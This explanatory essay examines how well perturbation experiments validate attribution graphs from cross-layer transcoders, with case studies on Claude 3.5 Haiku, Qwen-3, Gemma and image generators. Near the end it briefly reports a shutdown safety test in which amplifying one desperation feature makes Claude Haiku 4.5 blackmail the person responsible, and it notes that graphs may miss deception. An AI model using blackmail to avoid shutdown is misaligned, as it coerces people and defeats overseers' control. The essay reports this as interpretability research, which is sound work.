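Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes the output. A researcher suppresses A, and B falls. This was almost certain to happen, so it is weak evidence for the graph.

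The edge from A to B already measures how much A's decoder vectors add to B's input, and constrained patching changes those same vectors and sends them along the same fixed routes. If the range extends up to the layer where B reads, every MLP output in between is fixed, and the change in B's input is simply

change in input = (m − 1) × edge(A→B)

Only normalization can still alter this number, and it rescales the input without changing its sign. With a shorter range, the MLPs in between may interfere, but Ameisen and colleagues still describe direct effects as nearly forced, so the experiment really tests the knock-on effect on feature C and the output.

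In the toy graph from the first section, constrained patching is therefore almost certain to reproduce the fall in feature B's input from 4 to 1, and only the effect on the output is seriously uncertain.

This makes some of the acronym results weaker evidence than they seem. "Digital" has a direct edge to "say D_", so we would expect "say D_" to fall when "Digital" is suppressed. The fall in "say DA_" would be better evidence if "Digital" could affect it only through "say D_", but the table above shows that one "say DA_" feature gets 16% of its input directly from "Digital". To test the path through "say D_", a researcher would need to end the intervention's layer range before layer 11, where the first "say D_" feature in that table reads its input, and then check whether "say DA_" falls by more than the direct edges can explain.

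The addition experiment is a better test in this respect. The lookup features were nearly certain to drop, but whether the features for the final sum dropped, the answer changed, and the size estimate stayed the same all depended on later layers. If the model had been using the last digits in some way that the graph left out, reversing the features for those digits could have disturbed the size estimate too.

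A missing effect can also be informative. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from "Michael Jordan". Both lead to the answer "basketball", which the 18-layer model predicts with 65% probability. Removing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other supernode. This supports the claim that the two paths run in parallel, because if one depended on the other, removing the path it depended on would have weakened both.

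A feature's direct effect on the output can also be calculated without running the later layers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a CLT it trained on GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. For each feature, Goodfire added up the decoder vectors for all the layers the feature writes to, scaled by its activation, and measured how far the total pointed towards each possible year.

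Judging by the text examples that most activate it, one feature in layer 8 seems to detect later years. In the direct calculation, though, it promotes high numbers more or less regardless of the starting year, and can favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire suggests that the calculation may be misleading because it isolates one feature, whereas the text examples show the feature working among all the others. A perturbation test could help settle this by suppressing the feature for several starting years and checking whether the model's later layers make its effect depend on the year.

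### Why removal is often not enough

Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting a feature to zero barely changed the model's predictions, and that they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value instead. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than it typically gets. They describe their choice of scaling factors as somewhat ad hoc. They suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but that the experiments capture only part of each mechanism.

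Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the steered features carry a fraction p of some signal, and the rest of the signal is in places that the experiment doesn't touch. After steering, the share of the signal that remains is

1 − p + m × p

Removing the features (m = 0) leaves a fraction 1 − p of the signal. Cancelling the signal completely requires m = 1 − 1/p, which is −1 if the features carry half the signal and −5 if they carry a sixth of it.

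The rest of the signal may come partly from related features that the supernode leaves out. In the acronym graph, for example, a feature for "digital" in compound nouns also feeds "say DA_" but isn't in the "Digital" supernode. Some may come from the transcoder's errors, which constrained patching leaves in place and which make up about 14% of the input to the "say DA_" feature in the table. A feature may also write to layers beyond the end of the range, where the experiment doesn't alter its contribution.

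High confidence can also hide an effect. A probability of 99.2% for "DAG" means odds of 124 to 1 in its favour. Lowering its logit by 1 while the others stay the same reduces the probability only to 97.9%, and reaching 50% takes a drop of about 4.8. The change in the logit is therefore a more sensitive measure than the change in the model's answer.

But no one knows p in advance, so a researcher who keeps making the factor more negative until the output changes can always say that the features carried only a small part of the signal. If they carried all of it, a factor of −1 would reverse the signal. JumpReLU prevents transcoder features from having negative activations, so the model may never have received such an input in training. The output might then change because the input is unusual rather than because the model has lost the information. An effect at m = 0 is therefore better evidence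 than the same effect at −5. Steering an unrelated group of features by an equally large amount would help show whether a large push in any direction has the same effect.

### Redundancy and compensation

A model may also have two paths to the same answer, either of which is enough. Suppressing one then changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately could conclude that neither matters. Suppressing both at once would reveal the mistake. Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to a computation in parallel, and they argue that a mechanism can be important to identify even when the output doesn't strictly need it.

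Compensation is a different problem because it starts only after the perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues note that components that were inactive on the original prompt could correct for a perturbation and dampen its effect. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to an output, and when a researcher removes it, a dormant component becomes active and contributes 2. The output falls by only 1, which makes the graph look wrong even though the feature did contribute 3 on the original prompt. The researcher couldn't have foreseen this from the graph, because it shows only features that were active on that prompt.

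Freezing attention prevents one kind of compensation, in which the model attends to other words. This makes the test a cleaner check of the graph's edges, but a feature with a large effect in the experiment might have a much smaller one when attention isn't frozen.

When suppressing a feature doesn't change the output, the features between it and the output can help explain why. A graph might show feature A acting through B and then C. If suppressing A reduces C's activation but the output doesn't change, the path is probably real as far as C, and something else may be supporting the output. If B's activation falls and C's doesn't, the link from B to C is in doubt, although another source could be keeping C active. The researcher can then suppress B directly, or look for active features that were inactive in the original run.

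## How much of a graph do published experiments test?

A pruned attribution graph contains thousands of claims about a model, and a typical set of perturbation experiments tests only a small share of them. This share is called the experiments' coverage. The term also applies to prompts, because a mechanism confirmed on one prompt may not be involved in another.

### Counting a graph's claims

Suppose a pruned graph has 300 feature nodes and 20,000 edges, a typical size. A researcher forms a dozen supernodes of four features each, perturbs each supernode once, and records the effect on the other eleven and on the output.

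| Kind of claim | In the graph | Tested by twelve perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 300 features | 48, in groups of four |
| Edges | 20,000 | at most 1,056, visible only as 66 totals |
| Three-step paths to the output | about 300,000 | none separately |
| Layer ranges | perhaps 10 per supernode | 1 per supernode |
| Steering factors | any number | 1 per supernode |
| Inactive features | millions, all left out | none |
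| Prompts | 1 | 1 |

Twelve supernodes form 66 pairs in which the earlier one can affect the later one. Each pair contains up to 16 edges between individual features, so the experiments cover at most 1,056 edges, or about 5% of the total. But they give only one number per pair, so errors in individual edges can cancel out.

A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges has an average of about 67 incoming edges per node, so roughly 67 × 67 × 67, or 300,000, paths of three edges end at a typical node. Perturbing a supernode measures the combined effect of all the paths that start there, so it can't show which of them carried the effect.

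Ameisen and colleagues say that, ideally, they should be able to predict how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. Checking this for the example graph, with ten layer ranges and one steering factor, would take 3,000 runs instead of twelve.

Counting every claim equally understates coverage, because a few nodes hold most of the influence. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the 27 most influential nodes hold 70% of the influence on the output, and it takes 236 to reach 95%. Long paths also matter less than you would expect from how many there are. For the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from a token to the output has 2.3 steps in the graph made with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 in one made with per-layer transcoders.

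It therefore makes sense to test the most influential nodes first. However, the influence ranking comes from the graph, so it also needs testing. A researcher who tests only the highly ranked nodes will never find one that is wrongly ranked low.

### How the usual choices favour confirmation

Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies "very coarse". They usually perturb several features at once, check mainly the direction of the effects, and use the layer range that gives the largest effect. Each choice makes the test easier for a graph to pass.

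Perturbing a group can hide a mistake about one of its members. Suppose a graph shows six features in a supernode all exciting the same later feature, but in the model only five do and the sixth inhibits it. Suppressing the whole group will still lower the later feature's activation, so the experiment will seem to confirm all six edges.

Checking only the direction of each change ignores most of what the graph predicts. If the graph predicts that one supernode will lose 50% of its input and another 8%, actual losses of 5% and 60% would pass the check, even though they would show that the graph was badly wrong about the relative importance of the two paths.

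Choosing the layer range by its result can also bias the test. Suppose a supernode has nothing to do with the answer, and suppressing it over any given range is equally likely to raise or lower the answer's logit. With one range, the logit would fall half the time. If the researcher tried three independent ranges and kept the one with the largest fall, the test would show a fall seven times out of eight. With ten ranges, it would almost always show one. Real ranges overlap, so their results are correlated and the bias is smaller, but trying several steering factors as well would add to it.

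The best range varies from graph to graph, but a researcher could reduce the bias by using the graph to choose a range before running the experiment, or by publishing the results for every range. Ameisen and colleagues published every range for the individual "Analytics" features in the acronym example. The graph predicts a pattern of effects across the ranges, which is harder to match by chance than a single large effect.

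They also chose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams in their paper are sufficient, meaning whether the parts shown would be enough to produce the output. The diagrams leave out features that the model needs but that explain little, such as those that detect a maths problem. Any diagram without these features would fail a sufficiency test, even if it showed the interesting part of the computation correctly. But without the test, a diagram can omit an important mechanism without anyone noticing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing similar prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them. On a set of addition problems, for example, this would remove the features for "this is a maths problem" and keep those that depend on the numbers.

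In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) chose their feature labels and supernodes before they measured the results of any perturbation. This guards against a further bias, because researchers who had seen the results could improve them by dropping awkward features from a group. The study also gives the most weight to changes in the model's output, because constrained patching guarantees some of the effects on features.

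### Testing only the claims that matter

Ameisen and colleagues accept low coverage because they mostly use graphs to generate hypotheses. A researcher finds a short chain in the graph, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely", and tests it. The thousands of other edges don't need testing if nobody relies on them.

In the companion study, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes.

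When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, while "Texas" hardly changed. These results fit the graph, but suppressing "Dallas" can't separate the effects of the two routes, because both start there.

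A second experiment does distinguish a memorized link between Dallas and Austin from reasoning that goes through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues left the word "Dallas" in the prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link would still have favoured Austin, so this is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. It is also one of the few kinds of test that involve inactive features, since the California features weren't active on the original prompt.

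Both experiments involve only a handful of supernodes. That is enough to support the claim that an intermediate "Texas" step exists, and testing thousands of other edges would add little support. Coverage matters much more for the claim that something is absent. If someone inspects a graph for signs of deception and finds none, deception could still be present in the untested or unexplained parts. Lindsey and colleagues caution that finding no problems in a model when using their method would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance they would have missed the relevant computation.

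### How often does a graph lead to something worth testing?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, a researcher has to build and read about four graphs to find one mechanism worth testing. The estimate is informal, and it measures how often readers found a graph useful, not how often the graph's predictions came true.

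The published examples come from the successful quarter of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues count nine case studies in the companion paper, while Anthropic's summary for general readers refers to ten behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues describe the cases as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. They tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing the cases, which reduces the risk that they selected prompts because the perturbations worked. But clear graphs may be more accurate than confusing ones, so we can't infer from a high success rate on these prompts how well the average graph would do.

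Even within one behaviour, a mechanism may appear on only some prompts. In one case, Haiku ends the second line of a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the model starts writing that line, and steering them changes the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the CLT had no features for the planned words, and we can't determine which from the graphs.

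Researchers present their published cases as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. One well-tested prompt can establish that. To find out how common the mechanism is, they have to test it on many prompts, including ones that weren't chosen because their graphs were clear.

### What later studies perturb

Researchers can test many more prompts if software chooses the features, as in two 2026 studies. Hanna and Ameisen use a fixed rule to find features for words that Qwen-3 models plan to write. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tests feature groups from a newer version of the probe-prompting pipeline, which groups features by their responses to a few related prompts.

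| Study | Model | Prompts | Perturbation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 main cases | Suppressing supernodes | Supernodes on parallel paths | Directions mostly fit the graphs |
| Lindsey and colleagues, "rabbit" couplet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 couplet in detail | Suppressing planned words and adding another | Same steering at other tokens | Effect only at the line break before the second line |
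| Hanna and Ameisen, "a" or "an" | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 458 descriptions | Setting planning features to 0 or to 5 times their activation | Random features active at the same position | Clear effect on "an", almost none on "a" |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Couplets from a set of 985 first lines | Reversing one rhyme and adding another | Second lines written without steering | 14B model uses the new rhyme about 40% of the time |
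| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma 2 2B | 82 subjects, 2,762 swaps | Suppressing one subject's features and amplifying another's | Random features and equally influential features | 19% to 78% success, depending on the topic |

Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to find planning features for the "an" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". The rule selects features that are active on the last word of the prompt and either promote the planned word, "accountant", or have it in at least five of the ten texts that activate them most. It gave much the same features as a manual search.

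They set these features to zero on prompts that the model had completed correctly, and multiplied them by five on prompts that it had got wrong. Zeroing random features sometimes reduced performance, but multiplying them didn't improve it. The improvement from amplifying planning features is therefore stronger evidence than the decline from zeroing them, since almost any disturbance could make a correct answer worse.

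Hanna and Ameisen also tested a multi-step path directly. In the graphs, the "accountant" features act through features for saying "an", but they could also promote "an" directly. Checking the output alone could not distinguish these routes, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which blocks the path through the "an" features. Setting the planning features to zero then hurt performance less, and amplifying them hurt performance as often as it helped. This supports the idea that the effect runs through other features, as in the graphs.

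The study therefore covers many prompts but only a small part of each graph. Planning features carry a fairly small share of the total influence, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest may come from features that respond to the need for an article of either kind.

Broader testing can also count against a hypothesis, as it did in the couplet experiments. If the larger Qwen-3 models plan their rhymes as Haiku seems to, steering them towards a new rhyme should make them write a second line that leads up to it. The steering did change the rhyme and some of the earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word of each second line and had the steered model complete it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after the original line and after the line it had written under steering, so the new lines evidently didn't prepare for the rhyme any better than the old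 ones. The researchers' rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them, so the experiment may underestimate what the models do, but it gives little support for long-range planning.

### Random features as a control

Birardi and Paulo test whether their feature groups can change a model's answer to a specific alternative. For example, the model answers "Indianapolis" to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. They suppress the groups for Indiana and its capital, amplify groups from a graph about Minnesota, and check whether the answer changes to "Saint Paul". They do this for every pair of US states and for three other topics, 44,596 runs in total.

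Any large intervention might change an answer, so Birardi and Paulo compare each swap with three random sets of features. Each random set has the same number of features in each layer as the original set, but none from any of the concept groups for that topic. If the concept groups worked only because they contained many features, or because those features were in particularly sensitive layers, the random sets should work about as well.

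| Topic | Swaps | Success with concept groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

They also tried swapping the most influential features in each graph, using enough of them to match the total influence of the concept groups. Only 4.2% of these swaps succeeded for state capitals and 4.4% for books, so the concept groups don't succeed just because they contain influential features.

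The 72.8% success rate for the concept groups is the share of pairs for which at least one tested setting works. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo try seven combinations of the groups for the subject, the intermediate step and the answer, and keep the best. If the default strength fails, they also search for one that works. A researcher who had to choose the setting in advance would succeed less often. The search alone can't explain the gap between the concept groups and the random features, because Birardi and Paulo also search over strengths for the random features and keep the best of three sets.

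In the search, successful swaps cluster around two steering factors, with 47% near 2.4 and 40% near 6.9. Weak steering can leave the original answer in place and strong steering can disrupt the text, so an experiment that tries only one factor could easily miss an effect that another would reveal.

In three of the four topics, random features suppressed the original answer more than the concept groups did, although they almost never produced the intended new answer. This is a problem for experiments that only suppress a supernode and check whether the original answer becomes less likely, since unrelated features can have the same effect. Changing the answer from "Indianapolis" to "Saint Paul" is much better evidence that the labels are right.

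Even so, a successful swap mainly tests the labels. Some groups contain features that promote the answer directly, such as "Say (Austin)", and amplifying these could produce "Austin" even if every edge leading to them were wrong. Swapping only the features that represent the state is a better test of the graph, because the model then has to work out the capital from the state.

Birardi and Paulo's steering also differs from constrained patching. They let attention respond, which makes a success more impressive, but they add each feature's decoder vectors at several layers during the run, which can count the same effect more than once. This doesn't invalidate the comparison with random features, which are steered the same way, but it makes the steering factors hard to compare with those from constrained patching.

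A steering experiment can succeed while using only a small part of a graph. The Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B has 1,182 features after filtering. The automatic pipeline puts 458 of them into eight groups, and a human annotator put 21 into five. Birardi and Paulo used each set to steer the model from the other 49 states towards Texas, with automatic groups for the original state in both cases. The automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 states and the human groups for 38. The human groups contain less than 2% of the features, so their similar result does not test whether the graph is right about the rest.

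## How well do a graph's predictions hold when many features are perturbed?

Attribution graphs are fairly good at predicting which features matter most to an output and which features strongly affect each other within a few layers. They are much worse at predicting the size of an effect or what happens many layers later. The best evidence comes from experiments that perturb every feature in a graph, or a large set chosen by a fixed rule, because their results don't depend on a researcher picking a promising supernode.

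### Removing every feature in turn

Ameisen and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on their 18-layer model. The first tested the influence scores used to choose which nodes to keep during pruning. On 20 prompts, they used constrained patching to remove each active feature in turn, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They then compared three predictors of this change: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its influence along all paths.

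Influence predicted the effects of perturbations best, followed by direct edges and then activation. This is evidence that the multi-step paths in the graphs are at least partly right, because adding mostly wrong paths to the direct edges should have made the predictions worse. The result also supports pruning graphs by influence. But the test correlates the logarithms of influence and effect size, so it shows only that features with more influence tend to have larger effects. The correlation would be the same if every effect were half as large.

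In the second test, Ameisen and colleagues again removed each feature, but this time recorded the activations of later features in the graph. Each removal covered three layers, starting with the one where the feature reads its input. For each pair of features, they divided the change in the later feature's activation by its original value, ignored the sign, and compared the result with the earlier feature's influence on the later one. The Spearman correlation between the two averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts.

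A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For normally distributed quantities, a correlation of 0.72 means that, of two randomly chosen pairs of features, the pair with more influence will show the larger effect about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the examples that Ameisen and colleagues plotted, few pairs combined a strong influence with no effect, or a weak influence with a large one.

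### What does a correlation of 0.72 support?

The correlation of 0.72 pools pairs of features, some of which test the graph much less than others. When a feature in layer 5 is perturbed, the experiment fixes the MLP outputs in layers 5 to 7, so the change can reach features in layers 6 to 8 only by direct routes, and these direct effects are almost automatic. From layer 9 onwards, the result depends on MLPs that were free to respond. A separate correlation for each distance in layers would show how much of the 0.72 comes from the pairs that test the graph least.

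The same design can also lower the correlation. The influence score for a nearby pair includes paths through features in between, and the experiment blocks those paths. For a distant pair, the layer 5 feature may write to layers after 7, and the experiment leaves those contributions in place. So even a graph that described the model perfectly would score below 1. These points follow from how the test works, and nobody has measured how large either bias is.

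Another possible bias comes from the activation of the earlier feature. A strongly active feature has heavier edges in the graph, and removing it changes the model's computation more. It therefore tends to rank high on both measures, even if the graph is wrong about which later features it affects most. The first test accounts for this by including activation as a rival predictor, but the second does not. One remedy would be to calculate the correlation separately for each removed feature, because that feature's activation is the same for all its targets.

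The test ignores signs, so it would also count a pair as a success if the first feature excited the second in the graph but inhibited it just as strongly in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of three layers as arbitrary, and such choices can greatly affect the results. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) identified six ways in which such experiments often differ and tried them on three published circuits. Two of the circuits were much less faithful under more precise tests than their discoverers had reported. We should therefore expect 0.72 to change with the layer range and the method of removal.

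I would trust a graph with this score to suggest which features to test next, but not to be right about any single edge, because about one comparison in four is reversed.

### Comparing the responses of the two models

The third test compares the whole local replacement model with the underlying model. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models and made the same change at one token in each. At each later layer, they subtracted the original activations from the new ones to get a response vector for each model.

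They made three types of change: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random vector, and perturbing an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic. A random vector may point in a direction the model hardly uses, while the replacement model is most sensitive to changes in the encoder vectors' directions.

One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The squared error also depends on their lengths. If it is normalized by the squared length of the underlying model's response, predicting no response would give an error of 1.

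The two figures are consistent. Two vectors of equal length at an angle of 37 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.8, have a normalized squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The replacement model may therefore get the size of the response about right at first and go wrong mainly in its direction, although a response 60% as long at the same angle would give the same error.

The differences grow over later layers. The direction of the replacement model's response gets worse gradually, but errors in its size can become very large. If the response were twice as long as it should be, at the same angle of 37 degrees, the error would be 4 + 1 − 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no response.

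Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size. If a perturbation doubles the whole residual stream at some layer, the underlying model divides the stream by its doubled size, so the next component receives the same input as before. The local replacement model instead divides by the size recorded on the original run, so the next component receives twice its original input.

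Training a larger CLT didn't improve the predictions. Agreement in direction was similar for all CLT sizes, with signs of a slight decline in the largest, and the errors in magnitude got worse as size increased. Yet larger CLTs give graphs with better replacement and completeness scores, so choosing a CLT by those scores could produce a graph that leaves less unexplained but predicts perturbations less well.

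### Why do the case studies still succeed?

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with their successful case studies, and suspect several factors are involved. One is probably that the case studies use more lenient checks, such as whether an effect has the right direction, which predictions can pass even if they are too inaccurate for the third test. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

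The tests also differ in how much errors can grow. In the third test, both models run freely from the point of the change, so an error in one layer affects all later layers. In a case study, the underlying model can diverge from the graph only in the layers after the patched range.

The decay matters more for some claims than for others. The claim that suppressing the Texas features makes Austin less likely can be true even if the graph's estimate of the effect's size is off by a factor of two. With the same error, a claim that one path contributes twice as much as another could easily be false. A claim about a chain that spans most of the model's layers also needs more support than one about neighbouring layers.

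### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip a step?

The tests so far measure how large a graph's prediction errors are. In February 2026, researchers argued that CLTs are also systematically biased toward leaving out intermediate steps, because their training rewards it.

The argument starts from the penalty on feature activity. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active feature s costs an amount proportional to

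tanh( c × a(s) × ‖D(s)‖ )

Here c is a constant, a(s) is the feature's activation, and ‖D(s)‖ is the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4, or 2. With c and the activation both equal to 1, the feature's penalty is tanh(2), or about 0.96. Four separate features that each write one of those vectors would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or about 3.05. If an early feature can supply the output of a later step directly, the CLT avoids the penalty for a feature at that step. The other part of the training objective depends only on whether the MLP outputs are right, so it doesn't penalize the shortcut.

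To show that this can happen, the researchers built a tiny network with two MLP layers and set its weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network takes two pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, and outputs 1 if the numbers differ in both pairs and 0 otherwise. The first layer subtracts 1 from the gap between the numbers in each pair and replaces any negative result with 0. This gives 1 for a pair that differs and 0 for a pair that matches. The second layer adds the two results and subtracts 1, again replacing any negative result with 0.

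They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but never used a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is 1, and wrote both the results of the comparisons and the final answer. A per-layer transcoder, whose first-layer features can't write to the second layer, did learn the second step.

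If we erase the result of one comparison between the two layers, the network's answer falls from 1 to 0. The CLT's answer would most likely stay at 1, because an early feature supplies it directly. But suppressing that feature would lower both the comparisons and the answer, as the graph predicts. A test that steers only the CLT's features could therefore confirm the graph without revealing the missing step. To reveal it, the researcher would have to perturb the comparison itself, which has no separate feature in the graph.

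One reader of the argument replied that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying numbers other than 1 and −1. The network does behave oddly on such inputs: if the first pair is 3 and −1 and the second is 1 and 1, the first layer gives 3 and 0, and the answer is 2, even though the second pair matches. A lookup table trained on the original 16 inputs would not necessarily make the same mistake. One of the researchers welcomed the suggestion but pointed out that two different procedures can agree on every input, as two methods of multiplication do. On that view, correct predictions on new inputs would not prove that the graph shows the right steps.

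Another reader objected that a single layer can compute the same function, so it may not matter that the CLT uses only one layer. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the output, but less convincing if the aim is to find out whether a model reasons in steps or recalls a memorized answer, because a CLT that merges the steps would make the two look alike.

The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. In a CLT that the researchers trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders with a matching setup showed no such imbalance. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the most likely next token came from the first two layers, whereas the per-layer transcoders' contribution came from layers throughout the model. This is what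 we would expect if the CLT were taking shortcuts, but it doesn't prove it.

The researchers' most useful example is the MIT software licence, where Gemma follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The CLT's graph looks like pure memorization, with direct links from early token features to a feature for saying "sell". The per-layer graph also contains features that are active in lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these with a factor of −0.7 made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The model therefore seems to use a general grammatical step that the CLT's graph leaves out. One reader thought this might show only that the CLT missed a feature in this case, and a single prompt can't rule that out.

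The researchers suggested changing the penalty to count each layer a feature writes to separately. In the example above, the lengths would then add up to 4 instead of 2. Someone who had tried a similar change on Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how the active features were spread across the layers, so the penalty may not fully explain the imbalance. The tiny network shows that a CLT can skip a step and still reconstruct everything perfectly, but how often this happens in large models is unknown.

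### Features that look alike can have different effects

A graph's labels can also mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example from the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Two CLT features are active on the same token. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green, so a researcher would probably put them in the same supernode. Reversing one changes the model's answer to "Red", but steering the other doesn't change the answer.

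The two features differ in which later features they connect to. The feature that had no effect leads mostly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, while the other leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green instead, steering the first feature negatively changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

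They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one, and gave it different information each time. A score of 0 means the correct feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

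| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and its strongest later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the first score is equivalent to ranking the correct feature 2.8 on average, and the last score to ranking it 2.4. Guessing would give an average rank of 3, so the usual descriptions were hardly better. Goel and colleagues chose the groups because their features looked alike, so we can't infer from this how often labels mislead in an ordinary graph. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

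They found the same problem in features related to desperation. In one safety test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the test and refuses. Amplifying one desperation feature made it blackmail the person, but amplifying the other candidates did not. The effective feature's later connections pointed to acting out of desperation, while the other features' connections pointed to talking about it.

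Similar labels are therefore not enough to justify grouping features into a supernode. Suppressing a supernode that contains both "green" features would change the answer and hide that one of them has no effect. Removing the members one at a time could reveal this, but comparing where their outgoing edges lead before grouping them takes less work. The automatic method that Patel and colleagues use ignores those edges, so it is particularly prone to this mistake.

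The result is more encouraging for edges than for labels. The edges that helped Claude choose come from the transcoder's weights, combined with how often the features are active together. If those weights were unrelated to the model's real mechanisms, they should not have helped predict the effects of steering.

### The same kind of test in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied attribution graphs to FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images from random noise by removing the noise in four steps. The model processes the prompt and the image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The features come from per-layer transcoders, and each graph explains the input to one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one of the four steps.

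The researchers tested 86 graphs. In each, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed them one at a time from the original model, and measured the change in the input to each of the other 29. This gives 870 ordered pairs per graph and 2,580 removals in total. They let every later part of the model respond, including attention and the MLPs, which makes the test more demanding than constrained patching.

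They also ran the test on two other image generators. The last row repeats the language-model result for comparison.

| Model | Graphs or prompts | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell], graphs for image features | 51 graphs | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], graphs for text features | 35 graphs | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 80 graphs | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 graphs | 0.58 |
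| 18-layer language model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 20 prompts | 0.72 |

Mazur and colleagues consider 0.68 comparable to 0.72, though they note that the tests are not identical. They use only the 30 most influential features, which makes the comparison harder because features are more difficult to rank when their influence varies less. Graphs retain much of their predictive power when attention is free to change, and this is probably more important than the gap between the two numbers. However, the result for a single FLUX.1 [schnell] graph could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.90, so a researcher cannot infer much about a particular graph from a good average.

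Strong effects were easier to predict than weak ones. The Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to the largest effects, averaged 0.77 for the image graphs and 0.74 for the text graphs. Among pairs with weak or moderate influence, those with the same predicted influence could differ in real effect by a factor of ten or more. Researchers can therefore trust the strongest links more than the ranking of the weaker ones.

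The text graphs had a lower Spearman correlation than the image graphs, even though features account for more of the target's input in the pruned text graphs (84%) than in the pruned image graphs (46%). The streams differ in other ways, so we can't conclude that a higher share makes predictions worse, but it clearly doesn't guarantee accurate ones. On 30 targets, building the graphs with 1,500 backward passes instead of 500 raised the correlation slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69, and doubled the size of the pruned graph.

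The 86 targets come from the case studies of Mazur and colleagues, so they aren't a random sample. The rule for choosing features within each graph at least keeps anyone from also picking convenient pairs.

They also compared graphs with simpler ways of choosing features to steer. FLUX.1 [schnell] often paints a stop sign red when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed an image feature for red together with three text features, which they chose either from the graph or by a rule based only on activations. They tested eight prompts with 30 random starting points each, and an annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

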